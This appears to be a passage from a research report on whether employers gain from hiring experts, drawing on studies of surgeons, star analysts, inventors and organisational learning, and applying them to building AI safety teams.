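An employer might reasonably reply that it hired an expert so that nobody else would have to become one. Grant (1996), in *Toward a knowledge-based theory of the firm*, supports this view by arguing that knowledge resides in individuals and that a firm exists mainly to apply it, by combining what its specialists know. *Prospering in Dynamically-Competitive Environments* similarly defines an organisation's capability as the integration of individuals' specialised knowledge. A hospital, for example, needs its surgeons and anaesthetists to work well together, but would gain little from teaching each the other's job.

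By this standard, a recruit who spends eight years building on old ideas at a new firm is a success. Singh and Agrawal accept that this may create just as much value as learning by others would. They also point out that sharing knowledge takes time that an inventor could spend inventing. In their view, managers should push for more sharing only if they have reason to think employees share less than is good for the firm.

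Leaving the expert to work is easiest to justify when a job is urgent, as it was for the Frontier AI Taskforce before its summit. But even then, somebody else has to understand enough to choose sensible projects and notice when the expert is wrong. Otherwise, the employer is relying on the expert's judgement as well as their skill.

The reply also depends on the recruit staying. Tzabbar describes research with Rebecca Kehoe on firms that lost star inventors. These firms then made less use of the star's distinctive knowledge, and the drop was larger if the star had been heavily involved in the firm's work. They also explored more areas outside their existing knowledge. That may suit a company looking for new products, but it helps little if an organisation has to keep providing the same service.

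In another study, Kehoe and Tzabbar found that stars raised their firms' output of inventions but made it harder for other leading inventors to emerge. Compared with stars who rarely collaborated, those who worked closely with colleagues did more to improve other scientists' productivity and chances of leading research. So a firm that lets its best recruit work alone may get good results for years but have nobody ready to take over.

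### Who gets the benefit

Dependence on one recruit also gives that person bargaining power over pay, so the firm may produce more without becoming more profitable. Coff (1999) argues in *When Competitive Advantage Doesn't Lead to Performance* that the factors that give a firm an advantage also predict who will capture the gains, which may therefore never appear in the firm's results. Singh and Agrawal quote the management scholar Margaret Peteraf's remark that even a Nobel Prize-winning scientist is an unlikely source of lasting advantage unless something ties the scientist to the firm.

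Evidence from Danish manufacturing suggests that most recruits have much less power than this. Stoyanov and Zubanov (2014), in *The distribution of the gains from spillovers through worker mobility*, studied workers who moved from more productive firms to less productive ones between 1995 and 2007. They compared the estimated extra output these recruits brought with the changes in wages. The gain was about 0.1% of output a year. The hiring firms kept around two-thirds of it as profit, existing staff received about a quarter in higher wages, and the recruits got at most 8%.

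The recruits earned about 1.2% more because of what they brought, while existing staff earned 0.09% more. But recruits made up only about 2% of the workforce, so the rise for existing staff was worth more in total. Existing staff may have earned more because they had learned from the recruits, or because employers wanted to keep wages fair. Stoyanov and Zubanov could not observe whether staff had learned anything. Their estimates imply that the average recruit was nearly 10% more productive than similar colleagues if nobody learned anything, and no more productive if everybody learned everything the recruit knew. The firm's output would be the same in both cases.

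Stoyanov and Zubanov think the recruits' share is small most likely because employers can't easily see what a worker from a more productive firm will contribute. In support, they cite Balsvik's 2011 study of workers who moved from foreign-owned to domestic firms. Foreign experience is easy to see on a CV, and those workers earned about 5% more than similar colleagues, which Stoyanov and Zubanov calculate was 19% of the gain. But the Danish recruits' share stayed low for five years, which fits this explanation less well because their employers should have learned their value by then. Stoyanov and Zubanov suggest that recruits may still have lacked bargaining power because they would have had to prove themselves again at the next firm.

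Inventors with highly cited patents and AI researchers with published work and several job offers are much more visible than a typical Danish factory worker. They can probably claim a larger share, though none of these studies measured it. An employer can become less dependent on them by having existing staff work alongside them. But a recruit whose pay depends on being hard to replace has little reason to teach colleagues well, so the employer may have to reward the teaching as well as the work.

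## What do people leave behind when they change employer?

Even an employer that hires an expert only to do a job, not to teach others, needs the expert to perform as well as before. Whether that happens depends on how much of the expert's performance relied on the previous employer's colleagues, tools and procedures, which is called firm-specific skill. Comparing results before and after a move measures this imperfectly, because people gain experience over time and often move when their careers are going unusually well or badly. Some of the best evidence therefore comes from people who didn't move in the ordinary way, such as surgeons who work at two hospitals in the same few months and inventors whose collaborators die young.

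### Surgeons who operate at several hospitals

Most heart surgeons in Pennsylvania in the mid-1990s were contractors, and in an average quarter about 30% of them operated at more than one hospital. The anaesthetists, nurses and technicians usually worked for only one. This let Huckman and Pisano (2003), in *The Effect of Organizational Context on Individual Performance*, compare the same surgeon's results with different teams and equipment. Their working paper, which became *The Firm Specificity of Individual Performance* (2006), covers every coronary bypass operation in the state in 1994 and 1995, more than 38,000 operations by 203 surgeons at 43 hospitals. In a bypass, the surgeon grafts a piece of vein or artery around a blockage in a heart artery. About 3% of the patients in the study died in hospital.

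Some surgeons had very different results in different places. One operated on 143 patients at one hospital in 1995 and lost 0.7% of them, but lost 6.8% of 74 patients at another. After adjustment for how ill the patients were, the second figure was 3.6%, still five times the first. Huckman and Pisano picked this example for its contrast, however, and the second hospital may have been worse for every surgeon. For a fairer test they used logistic regression, which suits outcomes that either happen or don't. In simplified form, their model was:

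ln(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁ · cases here + b₂ · cases elsewhere + controls

The probability that the patient dies is p. "Cases here" is the number of bypasses the surgeon performed at the same hospital in the previous quarter, and "cases elsewhere" is the number at other hospitals. The controls include the patient's age and illnesses. If practice at one hospital helped the surgeon just as much at another, b₁ and b₂ would be equal.

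The two coefficients were far from equal, at −0.0111 for operations at the same hospital and −0.0007 for operations elsewhere. Ten more operations at the same hospital went with about 10% lower odds of death, and ten more elsewhere with less than 1% lower odds. Huckman and Pisano also report the effect of one standard deviation more operations, a measure of how much surgeons typically differ. At the same hospital, that increase (about 18 operations a quarter) lowered the predicted death rate by 0.34 percentage points, or 18.9%. At other hospitals, it (10 a quarter) lowered the rate by 0.01 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. The second estimate is imprecise, so practice elsewhere may help somewhat, but the difference between the two is statistically significant. Adding each surgeon's and each hospital's recent death rate to the controls changed little.

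Surgeons still took their training with them to other hospitals, typically up to seven years of it after medical school. But the extra benefit of recent practice did not detectably carry over. The effect on patients was modest overall. Huckman and Pisano estimate that if every surgeon had worked only at his or her main hospital, about 12 fewer patients a year would have died in the whole state, out of 598.

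Huckman and Pisano offer two explanations for the benefit of local practice. One is familiarity, since experienced surgical teams can often work together with very little talking. The other is influence, because a surgeon who brings a hospital many patients may get its best nurses and anaesthetists. To separate the two, they added the surgeon's share of the hospital's bypass operations to their analysis as a measure of influence. The estimated benefit of local practice fell by about a fifth but remained statistically significant, which suggests that familiarity explains more of the benefit. The evidence is weak, though, because surgeons who operate a lot at a hospital also tend to have a large share of its operations. With the measure included, the difference between the benefits of practice at the hospital and practice elsewhere was no longer statistically significant.

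The two explanations have different consequences for an employer. A hospital can assign its best nurses to a new surgeon on the first day, but it can't make the surgeon and nurses familiar with each other.

Cause and effect may also run the other way, because a surgeon who has always done better at one hospital may choose to operate there more. Huckman and Pisano used the number of operations in the previous quarter to reduce this problem, but that doesn't help much if the preference is long-standing. They also could not tell whether surgeons and staff had learned to work together or had suited each other from the start.

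### Star analysts after a move

Somebody who changes employer usually loses their old team, unlike a surgeon who splits the week between two hospitals. Securities analysts, who research companies and advise investors on their shares, might seem not to need their old team, because most of them stay in New York, follow the same industry and serve the same clients when they change banks. Groysberg, Nanda and Nohria (2004) interviewed people on Wall Street for *The Risky Business of Hiring Stars*, and 85% of them believed that an analyst's performance did not depend on the firm.

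Groysberg and colleagues followed 1,052 star analysts at 78 investment banks from 1988 to 1996. They defined a star as an analyst whom *Institutional Investor* magazine ranked among the best in an industry. The magazine asks money managers to score analysts on their earnings estimates, stock picks, written reports, industry knowledge and service, and ranks fewer than one in twenty. When stars changed employer, their performance fell by about 20% on average and had not recovered five years later. In the first year after the move, 46% of them did poorly.

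The average hides large differences between kinds of move, as Groysberg, Lee and Nanda (2008) show in *Can They Take It With Them?* Analysts who moved to a firm with lesser capabilities, or who moved alone, had the largest declines. Those who moved between firms with similar capabilities did worse for only two years. Those who moved to a better firm, or who brought team members with them, had no significant decline. In the magazine account, 57% of the moves were between similar firms, a quarter were from one of the six biggest banks to a smaller one, and 18% were in the other direction.

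One analyst who had left Merrill Lynch for a smaller bank described spending three days trying to get information from a company. At Merrill, an assistant would have had it within the hour. The analyst then tried to fill in a spreadsheet with industry data that Merrill had on hand but the new bank lacked. Other star analysts had depended on salespeople who passed their recommendations to clients, on computer systems that got their reports out before competitors' reports, or on a research director who told them which companies to cover.

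Some of the decline has other causes besides the loss of such help. According to Groysberg and colleagues, co-workers at the new firm often resented a star's pay and withheld information or refused to cooperate. The stars were also slow to give up methods that had made them successful. So an employer could match everything the analyst had at the old bank and still see their performance fall in the first year.

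A sceptic could argue that moving didn't cause the decline. Analysts get their best offers after their best years, and an exceptionally good year is usually followed by a more ordinary one. The research compared movers with stars who stayed, but this only partly solves the problem, because those who stayed may not have been at their peak. Still, a return to ordinary form doesn't easily explain why analysts who moved between similar firms recovered after two years, or why those who brought colleagues hardly declined. Analysts who moved to better firms didn't decline, but this is weaker evidence against the sceptic's explanation, because the big banks may have picked people who were still improving.

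The rankings are also based on clients' votes, so an analyst who moves to a small bank may drop in them because fewer money managers read the research, even if it is as good as before. Either way, the hiring bank gets less than it paid for. Investors seem to have expected this, because a bank's share price fell by 0.74% on average when it announced hiring a star.

How much an analyst's performance fell after a move also depended on the firm they left. Anand (2012), reviewing Groysberg's book *Chasing Stars*, reports that performance fell most among analysts from Merrill Lynch and Goldman Sachs, which trained their staff at length in their own ways of working. It fell least among analysts from Credit Suisse First Boston and Salomon Brothers, where skills were more general. An employer that recruits from the most impressive organisation in a field may therefore be hiring the people whose performance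 depends most on staying there.

Women, who made up 18% of the sample, had no significant decline. Groysberg argues that men's networks inside the banks often excluded women, so they built relationships with clients and the companies they covered, which they kept when they moved. Groysberg (2011), in *Transferable skills?*, adds that women chose new employers more carefully than men did. The sample may also have included too few women to detect a moderate decline.

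The job a star was hired to do mattered as well. Groysberg and Lee (2009), in *Hiring Stars and Their Colleagues*, found that the performance of analysts who joined a bank to strengthen an existing activity declined only in the short term, while that of analysts who joined to start a new one declined in both the short and the long term. This is compatible with Song and colleagues' finding that firms use recruits' knowledge more outside their core areas, because that study measured the firm's use of the knowledge rather than the recruit's own performance. An engineer who is the only person at a firm who knows a technology may have a large effect on the firm's patents while personally achieving less than before, because nobody there can help.

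### Inventors who lose a collaborator

A recruit leaves colleagues behind, and with them team-specific capital, which is the value created when particular people learn to work with each other. Economists have estimated this value by studying early deaths instead of job moves. When a colleague dies, the team-specific capital disappears, but the survivor keeps the same skills and usually the same employer. An early death also has little to do with how well the survivor's career was going, so studying deaths avoids the selection problem that affects studies of moves.

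Jaravel, Petkova and Bell (2018), in *Team-Specific Capital and Innovation*, combined tax and patent records for American inventors from 1996 to 2012. They looked at inventors who died at 60 or younger and had at least one co-inventor, 4,714 of them in the 2015 version of the paper. Like Singh and Agrawal, they used difference-in-differences, with the co-inventors of similar people who had not died as controls. Eight years after the death, the surviving co-inventors earned 4% less than they otherwise would have, and their patent count, weighted by citations from other patents, was 15% lower.

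Jaravel and colleagues found that the decline after an inventor's death came from close-knit teams, and that most of the lost value had built up as the inventors gained experience of working together. They ruled out, as the main causes, disruption to the firm, the survivor's loss of the dead inventor's contacts, and a junior inventor's loss of a better one's help. Value built up by working together is hard to replace by hiring someone equally talented, because a new pair has to build it again.

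Jaravel and colleagues' 15% doesn't predict how much someone loses by changing jobs. When a co-inventor dies, the survivor loses one collaborator but keeps the others and the laboratory. A recruit who moves alone may lose every close colleague at once, but those colleagues are alive and may still answer questions. The 15% could also understate what a collaborator is worth. *Filling the Gap*, another study of co-inventor deaths, argues that survivors gain bargaining power because their employer needs them to keep projects going. They may then get more resources or better conditions, which would offset part of the loss.

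Team-specific capital may also help explain why the IBM inventors with many co-inventors were less likely to leave, since they had more of it to lose.

Basketball is a simpler example, because spectators can see who passes to whom. *Lessons in Chemistry*, a paper from the MIT Sloan Sports Analytics Conference, uses data from the 2019 to 2024 seasons and reports that players shoot better as they become familiar with their teammates. The improvement is greatest for shots taken straight after catching a pass, where the shooter depends most on somebody else. Familiarity may eventually do harm, however, as Huckman and Pisano cite studies in which groups performed better the longer they had been together, up to a point, and then worse.

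### Why inventors seem to need their firms so little

One large study appears to contradict all this. In *Are Inventors or Firms the Engines of Innovation?*, Cabral, Bhaskarabhatla and colleagues (2020) analysed 37 years of American patents. The patents covered over 700,000 inventors at 2,500 listed companies, according to NYU Stern's *Research Highlights*. They estimate that inventors' own ability and knowledge matter five to ten times as much as firms' capabilities in explaining why some inventors produce more than others.

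Estimates like this usually start from an equation of the following kind:

ln(output) = inventor + firm + experience + year + rest

The "inventor" term is a fixed level of output that a person takes from job to job, and the "firm" term is a fixed level shared by everyone who works there. Moves between firms make it possible to separate the two. If people's output changes little when they move, most of the differences in output must come from the people.

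But an effect that explains only a small share of the variation can still cause an employer a large loss. Suppose one inventor averages ten patents a decade and another averages two. If a move cuts the first inventor's output by a fifth, to eight, that inventor still produces four times as many as the other. Most of the difference between them is still due to the inventors themselves, but the new employer gets two fewer patents than it expected.

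The equation also captures little of the surgeons' and co-inventors' familiarity with their colleagues. Its firm term is the same for a newcomer and for someone who has worked with the same colleagues for ten years, so the value of familiarity ends up partly in "rest". If two inventors always work together and move together, it may even end up in the "inventor" terms, because neither is ever observed without the other. So an estimate that firms matter little doesn't show that colleagues matter little. Cabral and colleagues' own results suggest the opposite, since highly talented inventors were attracted to firms that employed other talented inventors, even though those firms had weak capabilities of their own.

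Fields also differ in how much people depend on shared equipment and procedures. Groysberg and colleagues cite a study of 2,086 mutual fund managers that attributed 30% of a fund's performance to the manager and 70% to the institution, nearly the reverse of the result for inventors. Jobs within a single organisation can differ too. *When 'Stars' Migrate, Do They Still Perform Like Stars?*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, reports that in American football a player's job sometimes determines whether he can repeat a performance at a new club.

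Time pressure probably explains some of the difference between inventors and surgeons. An inventor whose new laboratory lacks an instrument can order one and still file the patent next year, but a surgeon whose nurse hands over the wrong instrument needs the right one within seconds. Work that people can do slowly, with equipment that many employers own, should be more portable than work in which several people have to act together quickly.

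Specialist knowledge seems to remain useful when workers change employer. In *Lost Knowledge and New Products*, Akerman and Holzheu (2026) used Swedish employment records to identify workers who had gained experience of a product at a former employer, and examined what happened when one of them died unexpectedly. For a worker with average experience, the death lowered the new employer's chance of starting to make that product by about 0.7 percentage points, or 27% of the usual rate. The worker must have brought the knowledge to the firm, or the firm could not have lost it. The firm would also have lost much less if colleagues had already learned it.

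### What a group can take with it

If much of the loss comes from leaving colleagues, an employer could hire the colleagues as well. This seems to have worked in the analyst studies, where stars who brought other analysts, salespeople and traders with them performed better than those who came alone. Groysberg and Lee found that moving with colleagues preserved some, but not all, of a star's performance in jobs that involved starting a new activity, where lone stars did worst.

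*Resetting the Shot Clock* (Saxton, Campbell and Banerjee, 2013) found a similar pattern in professional basketball. Players did worse after changing teams, but the drop was smaller if they moved as a group. The paper distinguishes skill that depends on a place from skill that depends on particular colleagues. Players who move together keep only the second kind, so they still have to learn the new club's way of playing.

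However, people who move together have usually chosen to, and groups that get on badly presumably split up. Bankruptcies help a little with this problem, because inventors have to leave whether they want to or not. Baghai, Silva and Ye found in *Teams and Bankruptcy* that inventors who depended on a team produced fewer and less influential patents after their employer went bankrupt. Those who moved to a new firm together became more productive. They still chose whom to go with, so the best teams may have been the ones that stayed together.

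Even a large group that moves together can fail. When the investment bank Drexel Burnham Lambert collapsed in 1990, the head of its equity business, Arthur Kirsch, took 70 professionals to County NatWest Securities, a British-owned firm that wanted to grow in the United States. Most of the stars among them left in less than two years because they could not rebuild their businesses without the rest of the organisation they had relied on, and Kirsch resigned in December 1992. Barclays' investment bank, which hired 40 star analysts and salespeople from Drexel in 1990, also gave up after heavy losses.

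Group moves can be hard on existing staff. In Saxton and colleagues' study, a club's existing players improved less after a group arrived, probably because the newcomers disrupted the way those players worked together. Hiring one person can have a similar effect if the employer takes resources from others to support the newcomer. IESE's *Why hiring star talent may undercut other employees and the company* (2018) describes research which concluded that, for this reason, hiring a star is unlikely to benefit current colleagues in many businesses.

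An employer that wants a working team, as Meta did when it recruited a start-up's team for AI work, therefore needs to integrate the team as well as hire it. In Anand's summary of Groysberg's research, successful group moves began with a period of courtship. The employer then integrated the group's leaders with its own, then the working methods, and finally the culture. If a job needs only some of the group, the analyst studies suggest choosing the people who work together most closely, even if others are better known.

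### What an AI safety researcher could take along

None of these studies covered AI researchers, but their work resembles that of several groups that were studied. Deciding which experiment to run, or finding out why a training run failed, is similar to an inventor's work and should be fairly portable. Testing a new model shortly before its release is closer to surgery, because the testers have little time and need tools that already work and quick answers from the people who trained the model.

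The evidence on analysts suggests that two kinds of move are especially risky for researchers. One is leaving a frontier lab for an organisation with less computing power and weaker access to models, which is a move to a less capable firm. The other is joining an organisation to found a safety team, which means starting a new activity. A researcher who does both at once, and moves alone, meets all three conditions under which analysts lost most. Moving from a small research group to a well-equipped lab should be easier.

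Some of the things a recruit leaves behind are harder to replace than others. An employer can grant computing power or authority almost at once if it is willing. Tools take longer, though a recruit who knows what a good tool should do can speed up the work. AISI built its own tools. Trust between testers and the people who train models probably takes longest, because it comes from working together.

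The table applies the findings to six things a safety researcher at a frontier lab might rely on. Its ratings are inferred from other occupations, not measured in AI safety work.

| What the researcher relies on | Rating (inferred) | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Research judgement and debugging skill | Portable | Cabral and colleagues attribute most differences in inventors' output to the inventors. A recruit may still be slow at first with unfamiliar code. |
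| Knowledge of past failures | Partly portable | The recruit remembers what failed and often why, but the detailed records stay behind and a confidentiality agreement may limit what the recruit can share. |
| Evaluation code and internal tools | Left behind | They belong to the old employer, like the banks' computer systems. Publicly available tools are an exception. |
| Access to models, training data and compute | Left behind | The new employer has to provide it. Analysts who moved to better-equipped firms had no significant decline. |
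| Trusted links to the people who train models | Partly portable | Former colleagues may still give advice, but the recruit has to build new links with whoever trains the models at the new workplace. A group move preserves only the links within the group. |
| Authority to delay a release | Left behind | It belongs to the post. A new employer can grant it immediately, but the recruit may need time to gain enough influence to use it. |

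## Which organisations absorb what their recruits know?

Even recruits with portable skills have to work with colleagues who do things their own way. Song and colleagues found that firms less tied to their own past technology made more use of recruits' knowledge, but they couldn't tell why from patent records. Dong Nghi Pham, Luis Rios and Maciej Workiewicz use a simulation in *When do firms learn by hiring* to suggest a reason. They see hiring as displacing knowledge more than transferring it, according to *Why hiring new talent doesn't always bring new knowledge*, an article from Pham's business school, Esade. A recruit's method usually has to replace one that existing staff use, and other parts of their work may depend on the old method.

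### Practices that depend on each other

Pham and colleagues describe an organisation's existing knowledge by its internal fit, which is how closely the parts of its approach reinforce one another, and its external fit, which is how well the approach works in its environment. Esade gives the example of a restaurant whose kitchen and waiters work together smoothly but which doesn't respond to what customers want. It has high internal fit and low external fit. A restaurant that is chaotic behind the scenes but keeps its customers happy has low internal fit and high external fit.

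Researchers often represent practices that depend on each other with the NK model, which Levinthal brought into social science from evolutionary biology, as *Human search in a fitness landscape* (2019) recounts. An organisation makes N choices, each with two options. In the version that *From Individual to Social Imitation* (2026) sets out, each choice contributes a value that depends on that choice and on K others. Performance, F, is the average of these contributions:

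F = (f₁ + f₂ + … + f_N) / N

If K is 0, the organisation can find the best option for each choice separately. If K is high, changing one choice also changes the value of many others.

It can be hard to adopt a recruit's practices one at a time. A team might test each AI model once, just before release, mark the answers by hand and write a long report. It then hires someone from a lab that tests models every week during training, marks the answers with software and posts the results on a shared dashboard. If the team only starts testing weekly, its staff can't mark the answers in time. If it only automates the marking, it spends weeks writing software that it runs once per model. If it only replaces the report with a dashboard, developers get a few numbers every few months and no explanation.

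Suppose the team's performance is 2m + r, where r is the number of the recruit's practices the team has adopted and m is the number of pairs of practices that suit each other. Two practices suit each other if both belong to the old approach or both to the recruit's.

| Recruit's practices adopted (r) | Pairs that suit each other (m) | Performance (2m + r) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 6 |
| Any one | 1 | 3 |
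| Any two | 1 | 4 |
| All three | 3 | 9 |

A manager who tried the new practices one at a time, and kept only those that helped, would reject all three, so the team would stay at 6 when it could reach 9.

Now suppose a less coherent team already tests weekly but still marks by hand and writes long reports. It scores 3 on the formula, and better computers add another 3 points, so it starts with the same score as the first team did. If it hires the same person, automating its marking raises its score from 6 to 7 and adding the dashboard raises it to 12, so it doesn't have to get worse before it improves.

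In Pham and colleagues' simulation, too, organisations with lower internal fit learned faster, even when they started with the same external fit as the others.

### Resistance and sudden change

In the simulation, individuals learn from the organisation's established approach, which changes as the organisation learns from them. Esade describes the result as a "tug of war" between what long-serving employees know and what recruits know. If the old practices fit together well, existing staff find them harder to abandon and keep pulling the organisation back to them. This resistance comes from the learning process alone, because the simulation includes no motives such as protecting a job or disliking a newcomer. This may be why, in Simon's thought experiment, a group keeps its way of communicating even as all its members are replaced.

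Pham and colleagues also found that a long period of resistance can end abruptly. Majority rule could produce this pattern. Suppose a team of seven, including the recruit, uses whichever method most of them prefer, and the recruit persuades one colleague to prefer a new method every three months. After six months, three people prefer the new method, but the team still uses the old one. After nine months, four prefer it and the team switches. The other three now work under the new method every day, so they will probably adopt it too.

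A manager who reviewed this hire after six months would probably call it a failure, and so might a researcher who judged learning by the team's output, as patent studies do. If the recruit resigned in the eighth month, the team might never switch, even though two colleagues had changed their minds.

Loosely organised firms learn faster mainly at the beginning. As their performance improves, they meet fewer potential recruits who know better than they do.

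Pham and colleagues found that hiring many people at once can backfire in complex environments, because the recruits give conflicting advice. A firm that performs badly may be tempted to do this because it has the most to learn. Good recruits would mostly agree if practices didn't depend on each other, since there would be one best way of doing each. But when practices do depend on each other, several very different combinations can work well. One recruit may come from a lab that relies on automated weekly tests, and another from a lab where experts spend a month probing each model by hand. Both may be right about what worked at their old labs, but a team that takes half its practices from each could do worse than if it had copied either.

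The model leaves out organisational structure, incentives and power, as Esade notes. In a real firm, these could strengthen the resistance, for example if a manager's status depends on the old method. They could also weaken it, since a director can order everyone to change on the same day. A simulation also cannot show how often such resistance and sudden shifts happen in real organisations.

### Newer and longer-serving staff

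University departments provide some evidence, because their staff lists show who was already there when a recruit arrived. *Learning by Hiring* (Slavova, Fosfuri and De Castro, 2016) studied 94 American chemical engineering departments from 1996 to 2004. It used a yearly directory of professors, so it also captured moves by people with no patents or publications.

Slavova and colleagues studied whether recruits improved the work of their new colleagues. They counted the existing professors' publications two years later, weighted by citations, excluding any co-written with a recent recruit. Their measure of recruiting combined the number of recruits with the standing of the journals where those recruits had published. They compared each department with itself over time, so lasting differences in reputation between departments could not explain the results.

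Recruiting had no detectable effect on existing professors as a whole. However, those who had joined two to five years earlier published more or better-cited work after recruits arrived, while those who had been there longer did worse. Slavova and colleagues estimate that going from no recruiting to an average amount would improve the newer group's performance by 2.3% and reduce the longer-serving group's by 2.5%. The sizes of these effects are less certain than their directions, because the usual way of converting the regression coefficients (0.033 and −0.013, with average recruiting of 4.01) gives about +14% and −5%.

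The result for newer professors fits the idea that people with fewer settled habits learn more readily. Slavova and colleagues argue that newer professors have fewer routines tied to the department and are more likely to talk to recruits. But they also suggest that newer professors compare themselves with the recruits and work harder, which would raise their output even if they learned nothing. The pattern held among associate and full professors alone. This makes competition for a permanent post a less likely explanation, though professors at any rank may feel they have to keep up with an impressive colleague. The pattern could also arise if a department was moving money and laboratory space into a new field, because its newer staff would probably benefit most.

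Existing staff gained less from recruits if their department's research covered many fields. They gained more if colleagues in the department often wrote papers together, but this effect was statistically significant only where collaboration was very common. Slavova and colleagues conclude that a department that has rarely recruited is unlikely to transform its existing staff's research with a single hiring campaign.

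### Recruits whom the firm already knows

People who have worked with a recruit before should find it easier to understand what the recruit knows. Tandon, Ertug and Carnabuci (2018), in *How do prior ties affect learning by hiring?*, tested whether this familiarity helps the hiring firm learn something new. They used patents to follow 6,399 moves by inventors to electronics firms between 1985 and 2000. A recruit had a prior tie if, in the five years before the move, he or she had shared a patent with someone who was at the hiring firm when the recruit arrived. The average recruit had about one such tie.

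Tandon and colleagues measured what each recruit knew by the recruit's earlier patents and the patents these cited. The hiring firm had already filed or cited some of these patents, and the rest were new to it. In the three years after a move, the average firm cited the new ones about seven times. Among recruits whose knowledge the firm used equally overall, having one prior tie instead of none reduced these citations by about 0.7, or 10%.

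Recruits with prior ties also built more on the hiring firm's own patents, and the firm made more use of what they invented after joining. By one measure their later inventions were less influential, receiving over a third fewer citations per patent, but their total citations were no lower.

Tandon and colleagues explain this with a model that the organisation theorist James March published in 1991, in which newcomers add new ideas only while they remain different from everyone else. A recruit with friends at the firm settles in quickly, most easily by working on what everybody already understands. Tandon and colleagues also cite experiments in which group members paid more attention to unfamiliar information when it came from someone they had no ties to.

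ESMT Berlin's *In hiring, the less you know, the more you'll grow*, which Carnabuci wrote for a general audience, advises companies to recruit from further afield. The study doesn't fully support this advice. Firms used more of everything that well-connected recruits knew, including, in the raw data, slightly more of their new knowledge. The 10% reduction appears only when the comparison holds constant the firm's overall use of recruits' knowledge. Prior ties shift the balance towards familiar knowledge, but an employer who wants as much new knowledge as possible may not lose anything by hiring an acquaintance.

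Firms may also hire through contacts when they want familiar skills. To allow for this, Tandon and colleagues looked for things that affect whether a firm hires through contacts but don't otherwise affect how it uses the recruit's knowledge. One was growth in the number of inventors in the recruit's field, which seems reasonable because it gives a firm more strangers to choose from. The other was the technological distance between the hiring firm and the source firm. This is more doubtful, because Rosenkopf and Almeida found that this distance affects how much knowledge firms use.

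### Generalists and people with authority

Generalists, who have experience in several technical fields, may be good at seeing how a recruit's knowledge relates to existing staff's work. In *Knowledge catalysts*, Tong and Lee (2024) found that a firm's existing inventors made more use of the knowledge recruits brought with them when more of those inventors were generalists, especially when the firm was entering a field that was new to it. Tong had reported the same pattern in a doctoral dissertation, *Individual knowledge specialization and the role of generalists in knowledge production* (2019).

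Firms with many generalists may differ from others in other ways, so Tong and Lee used changes in firms' mix of inventors that resulted when American states introduced research tax credits. These changes had little to do with any particular recruit. But the credits also made research cheaper. If firms responded by starting more projects, existing staff might have used recruits' ideas more even without extra generalists.

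This result can be reconciled with Slavova and colleagues' finding that existing staff gain less from recruits in departments with diverse expertise, because a diverse department may have few generalists. It can cover ten fields by employing ten specialists who have little to discuss with each other. A recruit then has one or two close colleagues, and the others learn nothing. A generalist knows several fields, and so may understand both the recruit and the specialists.

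To benefit from a recruit's idea, an organisation may need to let someone act on it as well as understand it. In *Power to the outsiders* (2020), Hong used data representative of Canadian businesses to study how much authority firms give outside hires. Firms that hired managers externally were more likely to go through major changes, such as reorganisations, when those managers had more decision-making power. Firms that hired skilled employees below management level developed more products new to the market when those employees had more authority.

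In the testing team example, authority would help because a manager who can change all three practices together avoids the drop from 6 to 3. But Pham and colleagues' model leaves out power, and Hong didn't test this mechanism. A firm that already wants to change may both hire outsiders and put them in charge, in which case their authority partly reflects plans the firm already had. Reorganisations don't always improve a firm, and staff can follow a new manager's orders without learning why those orders work.

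Recruits with long research experience can also win colleagues over without formal power, as they did in American biotechnology firms. *The diffusion of recruit knowledge and core technological change in organizations* adds that this experience is more valuable when the recruit's knowledge is distant from the firm's own, and vice versa. It advises firms that want to change their technology to hire people with both.

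### Hiring an inventor and shelving the idea

Akcigit and Goldschlag argue in *Where Have All the "Creative Talents" Gone?* (2023) that some employers may not want to use what a recruit knows. Suppose an established firm earns 100 a year from its product. An inventor has an idea that would raise this to 130 but cost 50 to put into practice. A new competitor that hired the inventor would take over the market and earn 80. The established firm would also earn 80 if it used the idea, less than the 100 it earns now, so its best choice is to hire the inventor and leave the idea unused.

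In general, let π be the established firm's current profit, λ the proportion by which the idea would raise it, and φ the cost of using the idea. The competitor would earn π(1 + λ) − φ, and the established firm keeps π if it can hire the inventor first. It can therefore afford to outbid the competitor whenever

φ > πλ

Under the same condition, the firm prefers not to use the idea, so Akcigit and Goldschlag's model predicts that inventors who join established firms will earn more and invent less than those who join new ones.

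They tested the prediction on the employment records of more than 760,000 American inventors, comparing those hired by large, older firms (over 20 years old, with more than 1,000 employees) with those hired by firms no more than five years old. Inventors who joined the large, older firms earned 12.6% more, but their innovative output was 6% to 11% lower. Promotion into management did not explain the difference. The share of inventors who worked for large, older firms rose from 48% in 2000 to about 57% in 2016.

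The results fit the theory, but they would also fit a failure to absorb knowledge. A large, old firm is likely to have many practices that depend on each other, so a recruit's idea may fail even if the managers want it to succeed. Large firms also tend to pay more, so higher pay isn't strong evidence that they were paying inventors not to pursue their ideas. The study measured the recruits' own inventions, not what their colleagues learned. Still, it is a reason for caution about absorption studies, because an employer may deliberately make little use of a recruit's knowledge.

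### A team without old habits

Pham and colleagues' results suggest that a newly founded team should absorb knowledge quickly, because it has few old practices for a recruit to displace. Evidence from Denmark gives this some support. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Three Things to Know About Learning by Hiring* reports that Danish firms that hired former company founders tended to have higher sales from innovation. The relationship was strongest in smaller, younger firms that were already innovating, and appeared mainly when the founders got middle-management jobs with real decision-making power.

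Extending this to a new AI safety team is an inference, because none of these studies followed a team from its first recruit onwards. The simulated firms had an established approach, even if its parts fitted loosely. The newer professors in Slavova and colleagues' study had joined departments that already had laboratories and senior colleagues.

A new team also usually belongs to an older organisation. A company that founds a safety team late has already settled how it trains its models and when it releases them. The team may be free to choose how it marks test answers, but it can't test every week during training unless the people who run the training agree. When the team needs that kind of agreement, its recruits face the company's existing habits, which may fit together very well.

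A new team has few habits, but it also has few people who could learn from a recruit. The evidence that colleagues need the right background is fairly good, since Tong and Lee's results agree with Cohen and Levinthal's argument about absorptive capacity. These studies don't show how many such colleagues a new team needs. Hiring a generalist early might help if they can follow several specialists' work. But Tong and Lee studied generalists who were at the firm before the recruits came, and one who arrives in the same month may be less useful.

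Like the struggling firms in the simulation, a new team starts with little ability and may hire many people quickly. If the recruits come from different labs, each may bring practices that worked well together at the old lab but don't work with the other recruits' practices. This risk is an inference from the simulation. It depends on how much the labs' practices differ and how closely those practices depend on each other, and none of the studies measured either for AI labs.

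Hiring several people from the same lab would reduce the conflict, and the studies of group moves suggest that they would also work better. But they may share blind spots, and if they recruit more of their former colleagues, Tandon and colleagues' results suggest that the team will lean towards what it already knows. The employer could instead give one person the authority to choose a consistent set of practices. Hong's findings make this look promising, though that person will probably favour their old lab's practices.

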